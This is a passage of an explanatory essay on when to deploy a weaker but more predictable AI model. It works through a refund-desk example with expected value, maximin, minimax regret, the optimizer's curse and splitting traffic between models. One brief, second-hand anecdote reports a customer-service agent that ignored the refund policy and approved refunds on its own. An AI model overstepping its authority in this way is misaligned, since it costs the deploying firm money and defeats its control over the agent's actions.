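# When to Deploy a Weaker but More Predictable AI Model

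## The choice and a worked example

Organisations deploying an AI model often have to choose between a stronger model that sometimes fails in unexpected ways and a weaker one that behaves more predictably. Engineers who build dikes face a similar choice between a design that does best if the forecast is right and one that does tolerably under most forecasts. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making such choices. Which model a rule favours depends partly on logic and partly on facts: how much better the stronger model does when it works well, how much harm a failure does, and whether stronger models really are less predictable.

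The deployer is the organisation that makes this choice and bears the results, and the developer is whoever trained the model. The EU's AI Act uses similar terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority" outside private life, and a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One company can be both. A typical deployer cannot retrain the model or look inside it, but it can choose among the available models and decide what to put around the one it picks.

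### Ways of giving up capability

The simplest way to deploy a weaker but more predictable model is to keep the version already in use. A new version with a higher average score can still be worse at particular jobs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, repeating each question fifty times per model. They counted a newer model as reliably worse at a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three test sets, but it was reliably worse at 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each set. A firm whose work resembles those questions would get worse results by upgrading.

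Returning to an older model usually makes some results worse too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one of the prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer version's correct judgments.

A deployer may not be able to keep the old version, because many models run on the provider's machines and every request to a model fails once the provider switches it off. A deployer that holds its own copy of the model does not have this problem. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, traced how open-source applications moved off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gave between two weeks and a year of notice. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, but only 40% of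 those late moves were repairs to a live system, and some of the applications were probably idle.

Choosing a smaller model is another option. Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent uses only a small part of what a large general model can do, so a small model tuned for that part should be enough. The paper also acknowledges the counterargument that a large model may do the narrow task well because it understands language and the world more broadly. *Position* (2026), a paper on business software, favours specialised modules directed by a small router over one large model that runs the whole job, and lists lower costs, clearer accountability and "narrower failure surfaces" as benefits. Both are position papers, and a smaller model is not necessarily more predictable.

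However, deployers give up a lot of capability without changing the model, by restricting the agent's freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed commercial models, and ten named models that were state of the art at the time. Sixteen teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One of them handles insurance approvals as a coverage lookup, then a review of medical necessity, then a risk check, and the agent has discretion only within each step. Another team let its agent write bug reports but not change the running system. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues write that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". One team also ran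 old models alongside new ones, because upgrades broke workflows it had built around the old models' habits.

Those percentages may not be representative, because the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. The answers also date from 2025, so the step limits may well have loosened since. But *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews at twelve companies. Seven of the companies used AI mainly as a coding assistant. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review or log analysis, and nobody at those four described an agent that completed a whole stage of the production process by itself.

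Fixed rules are the extreme form of narrowing. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) promotes a design in which the language model works out what the customer wants, and ordinary program code, which does the same thing every time, carries out the critical action. Salesforce sells this product, so it has a commercial interest in the design. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, lends Salesforce's account some support. In that article, a Salesforce marketing executive cites the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions as reasons for the shift.

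### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call a model unpredictable for at least three different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

One kind of unreliability is variation between repeated runs. A model given the same refund request five times may approve it three times and refuse it twice. Its consistency is the extent to which it gives the same outcome each time, which an average score doesn't measure. Suppose two models each handle 90% of requests correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of requests, say those that involve gift cards. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request. A firm can send gift-card requests to a clerk, but it can't pick out in advance the requests that the second model will get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy scores don't show such differences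 and proposes separate measures for the different kinds of unreliability.

A model can also be perfectly consistent and still perform much worse when conditions change. This change is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it handles in use. The shift can look trivial to a person, as when a customer writes "end my plan" where the test customers wrote "cancel my subscription", or a database returns its columns in a different order. It can also be seasonal. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC story, describes a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognise the new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until the company had several hundred thousand surplus units.

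In the remaining sense, a model is predictable if its deployer can foresee its failures. A deployer can tolerate fairly frequent failures if it knows where they will occur, or if the model's stated confidence drops before they happen. (Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success.) The same DigitalToday article has an example of an unforeseen failure from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, in which a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and began to approve refunds on its own. Viswesan attributed this to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not to a technical defect. Both stories are second-hand and name no company, so they illustrate the categories but don't show how common such failures are. The categories also overlap, since presumably nobody at the beverage maker foresaw the labels either.

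### Known probabilities and severe uncertainty

How much this matters depends on what the deployer knows about future conditions. In *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture on engineering decisions under climate change, Doss-Gollin (2026) describes a scale of uncertainty. At one end is a single known future. Next are probabilities based on good data, such as long records of storm surges, and then probabilities based on expert judgment. At the other end, experts disagree even about which outcomes are possible.

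That far end is severe uncertainty, also called deep or Knightian uncertainty, where no single set of probabilities can be justified over the alternatives. The border with expert judgment is fuzzy, as Doss-Gollin admits, and a refund desk could fall on either side. If a firm has ten years of records showing that the mix of requests changes drastically in about one month out of twenty, it has a usable probability. But any figure it writes down is close to a guess if it has just entered a new market with a model released six weeks ago.

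Leaving probabilities out is harder than it looks, because choosing which futures to test has much the same effect as assigning them probabilities. Doss-Gollin scores a dike by the share of imagined futures in which it performs acceptably. The dike passes in 70% of futures when sea-level rise is spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and in 90% when the futures are concentrated between 0.3 and 0.7 metres, though neither calculation uses an explicit probability.

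A decision is robust if it turns out acceptably even when the beliefs behind it are wrong. The corresponding quality in a model is stability, which means that its results change little across runs, wordings and conditions. Whether choosing a stable model is a robust decision depends on the payoffs.

### The refund desk

A firm wants to automate its handling of refund requests and has two models to choose from. Model C (capable) has better average results under test conditions, but its results fall sharply when conditions change. Model S (stable) has a lower average, but its results vary less. Model S could be an older version, a smaller model, or a frontier model restricted by strict rules.

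The firm considers three possible states of the environment. In state 1, conditions match the tests. In state 2, they differ somewhat, for example because customers have started to send photographs with their requests. In state 3, they differ greatly, as they might after the firm takes over a competitor with its own products and refund terms. The table gives the monthly net benefit in thousands of dollars. All figures are fictional.

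| | State 1: as tested | State 2: somewhat different | State 3: greatly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, case A (failure is cheap) | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Model C, case B (failure is costly) | 100 | 60 | −80 |
| Model S, both cases | 60 | 55 | 30 |

Cases A and B differ in one cell. In case A, clerks might check each refund before the firm pays it, so a bad month for Model C would mean wasted time and little benefit. In case B, the model pays customers directly, so in a bad month the firm loses money it never recovers. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable acting alone.

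Model C is ahead by 40 in state 1 and by 5 in state 2. In state 3, Model S is ahead by 10 in case A and by 110 in case B. If one model were ahead in every state, every reasonable rule would pick it. Doss-Gollin traces the disagreements between rules to such changes in which option is ahead. Model S is only relatively stable, since it loses half its benefit between state 1 and state 3.

The table represents distribution shift well but the other two kinds of unpredictability badly. Variation between runs mostly cancels out over a month. If the firm handles 10,000 requests and the model has an independent 10% chance of error on each, it will make about 1,000 errors, give or take a few dozen. The inconsistency may infuriate individual customers, but it barely changes the monthly figure. The table also omits failures that nobody foresees, because it can include only the states that someone thought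 to write down. Even the −80 is a simplification, because a real firm would seldom know in advance how bad its worst month could get.

The table also contains no probabilities, and the firm should not infer them from the number of columns. If it treated all states as equally likely, splitting state 3 into "new products" and "new refund terms" would raise the probability it assigns to drastic change from a third to a half, though nothing about the world had changed.

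### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on the choice between Model C and Model S. A formal argument can show which option follows from a rule and a set of payoffs, and sometimes that a rule has consequences its defenders would not accept, but it cannot show that a real deployer's payoffs match the table. Computer comparisons test the rules on thousands of artificial decisions to measure how often each does well, but the results hold for decisions like those the programmer generated, and the dike example suggests that this limit can matter a great deal. In a controlled measurement such as Xu and Wu's, the researchers change the model and keep the rest of the request the same, so they can attribute any difference to the model. However, their questions came from public tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and results at a refund desk may differ. Observation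 of systems in use, as in the interviews by Pan and colleagues, covers real deployers with real stakes, but nobody ran the same desk for the same month with the other model, so a restricted agent that did well may have done so for reasons other than its restrictions.

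## The expected-value argument

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the refund firm gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In case A, where failure is cheap, Model C's expected monthly benefit in thousands of dollars is

0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 84

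In case B, where failure is costly, the last term becomes 0.1 × (−80) and Model C's total falls to 74. Model S scores 56 in both cases. The rule therefore favours Model C even in case B, where using it gives the firm a one-in-ten chance of losing $80,000 in a month.

### Why many theorists consider the rule binding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes that theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to an end. Utility measures how much the chooser prefers a result, and it need not rise in proportion to money. Money is a reasonable substitute for utility when a firm could easily absorb any result in the table.

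One defence of the rule is that if a firm makes the same kind of bet many times, and the bets are independent, its average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several objections: many decisions come up only once, the bets may not be independent, and an almost certain result is still not guaranteed. The first objection is fairly weak for a refund desk, because a single choice of model covers thousands of requests.

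In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a defence that does not depend on the choice being repeated. It starts from axioms, which are conditions that reasonable preferences should satisfy. For instance, preferences should be complete (of any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which a state of the world should not affect the choice between two options if both give the same result in that state.

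If both models earned 55 in state 2, they would differ only in states 1 and 3. In case B, Model C would earn 100 in state 1 and −80 in state 3, while Model S would earn 60 and 30. According to the principle, the firm should make the same choice whether the shared result is 55, 500 or −500. That seems sensible, since the firm's choice of model doesn't affect the shared result.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all of his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. The theorem derives these probabilities from the preferences rather than assuming them. So if a firm's preferences among bets on state 3 satisfy the axioms, they imply a probability for state 3, even if the firm says it has none.

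The theorem assumes that for every result there is an option that yields it in every state, and critics find many such options absurd. Also, a person's choices can fit a set of probabilities without the person actually holding those probabilities, because other descriptions can fit the same choices.

### Break-even probabilities

A firm that doubts its probabilities can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change the choice. Hold state 2 at 0.2 and write p for the probability of state 3, so that state 1 has probability 0.8 − p. Model C's lead over Model S is then

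- in case A: 40(0.8 − p) + 5(0.2) − 10p = 33 − 50p
- in case B: 40(0.8 − p) + 5(0.2) − 110p = 33 − 150p

The lead disappears at p = 0.66 in case A, where failure does little harm, and at p = 0.22 in case B, where it does much more. The firm should therefore choose Model S in case A only if it thinks drastic change is much more likely than not, while in case B a probability slightly above one in five is enough.

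The second figure also depends somewhat on state 2. In case B, the break-even point is about 0.27 if state 2 is impossible and 0.17 if state 2 has a probability of 0.4. If a firm's records show drastic change in one month out of twenty, its rate of 0.05 is well below all of these figures.

### When expected value favours the steadier model

In the table, Model S has the higher expected value only if drastic change is fairly likely. It can also have the higher expected value under ordinary conditions if the deployer can anticipate its failures.

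Suppose Model C handles 90% of requests correctly and fails on the other 10% without anyone noticing in time. Model S handles only 80% correctly, but it recognises the remaining 20% as too hard and hands them to a person. Let a success be worth 1, an uncaught failure cost L, and a hand-off cost k. The expected value per request is

- Model C: 0.9 − 0.1L
- Model S: 0.8 − 0.2k

Model S has the higher expected value when 0.1L > 0.1 + 0.2k, or L > 1 + 2k. If k is 0.5, the threshold is 2. If an uncaught failure then costs 5, Model C is worth 0.4 per request and Model S is worth 0.7. Even a firm that isn't cautious about risk would prefer Model S here, because it earns more on average.

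The hand-off cost k is the cost of the clerk's time minus the value of the request the clerk completes. If the time costs 1.5 and the request is worth 1, k is 0.5. If the time costs less than the request is worth, k is negative and the threshold falls below 1.

This comparison assumes that Model S recognises every request it would get wrong, which depends on its calibration. If it hands over only 15% of requests and fails unnoticed on 5%, the threshold for L becomes 2 + 3k, or 3.5 when k is 0.5. The result also depends heavily on the assumed gap between the models. If Model C succeeded on 98% of requests, Model S would win only when L exceeded 9 + 10k, or 14 for the same k, even with perfect hand-offs. So as strong models improve, the case for the weaker one increasingly depends on failures causing very large losses.

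Real models show a similar trade-off. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models excerpts from US court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings a cited case stood for. The correct answer was "none of these" for 31% of the items. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed, and sent the other items to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%. Needless reviews, where the right holding was on the list but the item still went to a person, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

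The share of correct answers fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. In the notation above, the checked system has the higher expected value once L exceeds roughly 0.06 + 1.08k, or 0.6 when k is 0.5. This threshold is much lower than 2 because the check loses almost no correct answers. A firm with this option might not need a weaker model.

Demir also varied the weight given to a wrong citation relative to a needless review. When the two counted equally, a cheap model alone did nearly as well as anything else. When a wrong citation counted five times as much, a combination of two models was best for every pair. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of the true ratio in legal research.

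Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the same kind of calculation and recommend the most powerful model available. They put dollar prices on errors and delays, then compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with cheaper models on hard mathematics questions. When they ignored delay, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20 (the abstract gives $0.01).

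This result is consistent with the formula, because when errors are expensive, both favour the model with fewer uncaught failures, which could be either the stronger or the weaker one. In the mathematics test, the stronger models made fewer errors, and no model could hand a question to a person. In the formula, Model S fails more often than Model C, but a person takes over before its failures do any damage.

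L may be harder to estimate than the failure rate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. This gives $333, although they introduce the estimate as "about $1,000". The estimate also leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

Misjudging how bad an outcome would be can matter more than misjudging its probability. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, calculated and simulated the losses from both kinds of error in simple choices between two actions. Errors in severity did as much damage as errors in probability and sometimes more, partly because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, while an estimate of severity has no such limit.

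### When the probabilities are hard to defend

A firm entering a new market may have no good reason to give state 3 a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.3. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that researchers with missing data commonly have "little credible basis to choose a prior", meaning a probability distribution set before seeing the evidence. They call strong conclusions drawn from such poorly supported assumptions "incredible certitude".

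The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised an example in which people seem to reject precise probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second differs from the first only in that both bets now pay out on yellow.

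Defenders of expected value can reply that these preferences are a mistake, and some philosophers argue that there is no good practical reason to avoid unknown odds. On this view, a deployer that prefers a familiar model merely because its odds are known makes the same mistake. But someone who finds the urn preferences reasonable after reflection will probably take them as evidence against the axiom.

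A more practical reply is that the firm rarely needs an exact probability. Suppose it can only place the probability of state 3 between 0.1 and 0.4, with state 2 still at 0.2. In case A, Model C leads by 13 to 28 across that range, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. In case B, the result ranges from Model C leading by 18 to Model S leading by 27.

In case B, expected value doesn't give an answer until the firm narrows the range. The firm can look for more evidence, or it can use a rule that gives some weight to the worst case. Savage's theorem doesn't help much in choosing a probability for state 3. If the firm picks Model S, it acts as though that probability is at least 0.22, but that doesn't show whether 0.22 was sensible. Dominitz and Manski don't rank expected value above rules that don't use probabilities. In their view, decision theory treats each as a reasonable way to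 choose once the chooser has discarded any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

### Copies that fail together

The long-run argument relies on independent cases. It is weaker when copies of one model replace a hundred clerks who make different mistakes on different days, because the copies are the same program and tend to make the same mistakes.

Even a slight dependence has a large effect. Let n be the number of requests, q the error rate, and ρ the correlation between errors on any two requests. The standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

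√( n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with a 10% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 30 if errors are uncorrelated and about 300 if the correlation is only 0.01. With that correlation, the error rate over 10,000 requests varies as much as it would over about 100 independent ones.

Dependence also makes past results a poor guide. A model might have an error rate of 5% in a normal month and 65% in a bad one, with a one-in-twelve chance that any given month is bad. Its average error rate would be 10%. But there is about a 35% chance that a whole year passes without a bad month, and a firm would then conclude from its records that the error rate is 5%.

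Using a second model or a second attempt helps less than it would if failures were independent. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, report that small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. In systems where a small model passes hard questions to a large one, they therefore let the small model decline some questions outright. On average, the systems then declined 4.1% more often, made 5.0% fewer errors and cost 13.0% less to run. Zellinger and Thomson also point out that repeated attempts at one question are not independent, so asking again doesn't reliably produce a correct answer.

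The expected value is the same whether errors come singly or in clusters, and Savage's argument doesn't require errors to be independent. The payoff table already allows for clusters, since state 3 is a month in which many requests go wrong together. A firm that notices the cluster early can switch the model off and lose less than 80. But the firm can't rely on its large number of requests to protect it from a bad result, so it matters whether it could survive one.

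### Losses that end the firm

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. On average the buyer gains 1,000. Bernoulli thought a rich man should buy it and a pauper should not, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt the pauper far more. Expected utility is meant to account for this difference, which expected value in money leaves out.

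Suppose the refund firm has $70,000 in reserve and can't borrow, so a month at −80 closes it. If each month has an independent 10% chance of being in state 3, a firm using Model C in case B has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of surviving the year. The average of 74 per month is therefore a poor guide to what the firm will earn, because it will probably close before the year ends.

The reply is that the firm has left out most of the loss, because if it closes, it also loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth F, Model C's expected value in case B is 74 − 0.1F, which is below Model S's 56 whenever F exceeds 180. That is little more than three months of Model S's expected benefit, so expected value favours Model S for almost any firm worth keeping open. Ruin is therefore not a counterexample to the expected-value rule if the deployer counts the full loss, though a firm's future profits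 are hard to estimate.

This reasoning gives little support to a large company for which $80,000 is a trivial sum. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who maximises expected utility and, however rich, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. He proved that this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. The second refusal is absurd, so the diminishing value of money can't sensibly justify such caution over small stakes.

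Some theorists therefore think it rational to dislike a wide spread of results for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this attitude leads to some preferences that no expected-utility calculation can reproduce. A large company that chooses Model S in case B at a probability of 0.1 would need to defend an attitude like this or show that a bad month costs more than the refunds, perhaps through lost customers.

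### The optimizer's curse

So far the figures for each model have been taken as given, but in practice they are estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the bias that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when chance has raised its estimate.

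*Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If a firm tests 30 equally good combinations of model and instructions, each on its own sample of 200 requests, the error in each score might have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring combination would then look about 4 points better than it is.

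The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time.

An inflated estimate need not mean a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest one is usually still the best choice, but the firm should expect less from it than estimated. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much less certain than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One has an accurate label of 50, and nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine of those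 boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

Model C may resemble the box labelled 60. If it came out a few weeks ago, the firm has only a short trial to go on, while Model S may have years of records. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: start from a prior based on similar cases and pull each estimate towards it, with the least certain estimates moving most. If both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the corrected estimate is

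w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true values among similar deployments, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. Suppose similar deployments have earned 40 per month on average, with τ = 20. For the firm's estimates in case B, σ is 40 for Model C and 10 for Model S.

| | Estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (w) | Corrected estimate |
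|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, case B | 74 | 40 | 0.2 | 46.8 |
| Model S | 56 | 10 | 0.8 | 52.8 |

The correction reverses the ranking, though the firm still follows expected value and has no special aversion to risk.

However, the result depends on the prior. With these errors, Model S has the higher corrected estimate only if the prior average is below 50. At a prior average of 60, the corrected estimates are 62.8 for Model C and 56.8 for Model S. Several commenters on the same post ask where the prior should come from, and a firm with few comparable deployments has no good basis for choosing one.

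*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta presumably has many past results to build a prior from.

The refund firm might do better to extend the trial. If more testing left Model C's estimate at 74 but cut its error from 40 to 20, the corrected figure would be 57. Model C would then be ahead even with the prior average of 40.

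## Worst-case and regret rules

A firm that can't defend any probability for state 3 can still choose between the models, because some rules use only the payoff table. The two best known are maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, and minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 as an alternative.

### Maximin

Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. If w(m, s) is the result of model m in state s, the firm should choose the model with the highest value of

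min over s of w(m, s)

In case A, where failure does little damage, Model C's worst month brings in 20 and Model S's brings in 30. In case B, the worst months are −80 for Model C and 30 for Model S. Maximin picks Model S in both cases. The size of the gap makes no difference, so maximin would still pick Model S even if Model C earned 29 in state 3 and a million in each of the other two.

Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage objected to this pessimism. The pessimism is easier to defend when someone hostile can influence the conditions the model faces. Fraudsters who probe a refund desk will look for wording or documents that make the model fail, so the firm will meet its worst conditions more often than it would by chance. That reason doesn't apply to changes such as a takeover or a new product line, which aren't meant to make the model fail.

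Maximin can also fail to distinguish between options. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) calls the rule "often uninformative" for choosing among policies that depend on trial data, because every policy can have the same worst case. Suppose the refund firm added a fourth state in which a new law forbids automated refunds and either model costs it 100. Both models would then have a worst case of −100, so maximin would rank them equally, although the new law has no bearing on which model is better. The rule still matters, partly because some critics regard info-gap, a more recent method for severe uncertainty, as a form of it.

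### Minimax regret

Regret here is an amount of money and not a feeling. In a given state, a model's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available in that state:

regret(m, s) = (max over d of w(d, s)) − w(m, s)

where d runs over all the available models. Minimax regret picks the model whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
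| Model C, case A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model S, case A | 40 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Model C, case B | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Model S, case B | 40 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

The rule picks Model C in case A and Model S in case B. The law against automated refunds would not affect these choices, since both models would have zero regret in that state.

Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. Minimax regret does not always favour caution, because it counts a missed gain in the same way as a loss. In case A, choosing Model S means giving up 40 in an ordinary month to save 10 in a bad one, and of the two rules only minimax regret takes the 40 into account.

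The difference is easier to see if Model C's result in state 3 is a variable, x, and the rest of the table stays the same. Maximin picks Model C only if x is above 30. Minimax regret picks it if x is above −10, because its shortfall in state 3, 30 − x, is then smaller than the 40 it gains in state 1. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, expected value picks Model C if x is above −260. So minimax regret is much less cautious than maximin but far more cautious than expected value, at least when drastic change is improbable.

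Doss-Gollin's lecture compares three dike heights under six rules, and each height wins under at least one. The medium dike wins under both maximin and minimax regret. The high dike has the best average when all scenarios get equal weight, and the low dike has the best single result. Doss-Gollin also repeats an older warning that a design can score well on its worst case without being the best design in any scenario. A deployer who looks only at worst cases could choose such a model.

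Minimax regret can also favour the model with the better test score when the firm's only evidence is a trial. Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven (2025), in *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty*, study a shopper who picks the product with the highest average rating. If every product has the same number of ratings, this policy's largest expected regret shrinks as ratings accumulate, and no other policy can make it shrink at a fundamentally faster rate. With unequal numbers, their upper limit on regret depends on the product with the fewest ratings. They also found a case in which adding ratings for only one product increased the largest expected regret. For the refund firm, this suggests that another year of records on Model S would help less than a longer trial of Model C. But the result assumes that future experience comes from the same distribution as the ratings, which a firm worried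 about state 3 can't rely on.

You can find the minimax-regret choice by hand in a table this small, but exact solutions are rare when the choice depends on trial data. In one example with a known solution, which had two treatments and 300 observations of each, Guggenberger and Huang needed 51 minutes on a desktop computer to get within a rounding error of that solution.

### Splitting the traffic

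So far the firm has given all its requests to one model. If it can divide them, minimax regret favours doing so in both cases. Suppose it sends a randomly chosen share z to Model C and the rest to Model S. Suppose also that benefits add up across requests, so that a model handling a quarter of the requests earns a quarter of its figure in the table. In case B, the regret is then 40(1 − z) in state 1 and 110z in state 3. One falls as z rises and the other grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

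40(1 − z) = 110z, which gives z = 40/150, or about 0.27

Sending 27% of requests to Model C lowers the largest regret from 40 to 29.3. Regret in state 2 is below 4, so it doesn't affect the maximum. More generally, if G is Model C's largest lead over Model S in any state and H is its largest shortfall, sending a share G/(G + H) of requests to Model C minimizes the largest regret, which is then GH/(G + H). In case A, sending 80% to Model C lowers the largest regret from 10 to 8.

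In case B, the split would also keep the firm open in state 3. It would earn about $700, whereas Model C alone would lose $80,000 and close the firm, which has only $70,000 in reserve. In state 1, the split would earn $70,700, compared with $60,000 for Model S alone.

The other two rules don't recommend splitting here. Maximin assigns every request to Model S, because any share for Model C lowers the result in state 3. Expected value assigns every request to whichever model has the higher average. Manski points out more generally that when benefits are additive, a planner who maximises expected welfare will normally give everyone the same treatment, while one who minimises the largest regret will divide people between treatments.

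The economist Charles Manski has argued for such divisions for years, mostly in medicine and public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that is always fatal without the right treatment. Researchers have two candidate treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and that taking both is fatal. Everybody lives or everybody dies if a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, whereas half will certainly survive if it gives each treatment to half the population. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy. The case for splitting becomes stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because the first wave shows which treatment works and everyone in the second can have it.

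In Manski's school example, the share changes as evidence comes in. Pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the existing curriculum, and the average under a new programme could be anything from 0 to 4. The regret formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%, of pupils to the new programme. Each year's results narrow the range, and in Manski's invented figures the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A district that had kept the old curriculum would have learned nothing about the new one. *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* describes this as a drawback of deferring to the status quo. The same drawback applies to a firm that keeps an old model because it has no records on the new one.

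A refund desk would probably learn less than the school district. If it gets 10,000 requests a month, a 27% share gives Model C about 2,700 of them, easily enough to measure how well it does in state 1. But the firm would learn little from them about state 3 until state 3 occurs. To justify a larger share, it needs evidence about Model C's losses in that state. If a test on the competitor's old refund requests showed that Model C would lose 20 rather than 80 in state 3, Model C's share would rise to 40/90, or 44%.

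Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, concludes that when it is unclear which policy is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a split unless fixed costs are large or an ethical rule forbids it. In the refund example, running two models is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10.7 to monthly costs in case B, or less than 2 in case A. In case A, a modest maintenance bill for the second system would make Model C alone the better choice.

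Randomly splitting customers between models is ethically difficult because two customers with identical requests may get different answers. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals" often rule out a split. Manski's paper on diversified policy responds that everyone has the same chance of each treatment before the draw, and that societies already accept random tax audits and calls for jury service.

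The total benefit may also differ from the sum of the benefits in each case, because decisions in one case can affect others. Manski's example is carbon emissions, where one emitter's conduct affects the global climate. At a refund desk, customers might resubmit refused requests until they reached the more lenient model, and its mistakes would then spread well beyond its 27% share of requests.

A firm that can't split its work between the models could instead choose one at random, with a 27% chance of using Model C for everything. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that randomising this way improves performance under minimax regret when performance is averaged over the draw. But the firm would still use one model for the whole month, and if it drew Model C in case B, it would face the full loss of 80.

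### Which states belong on the list

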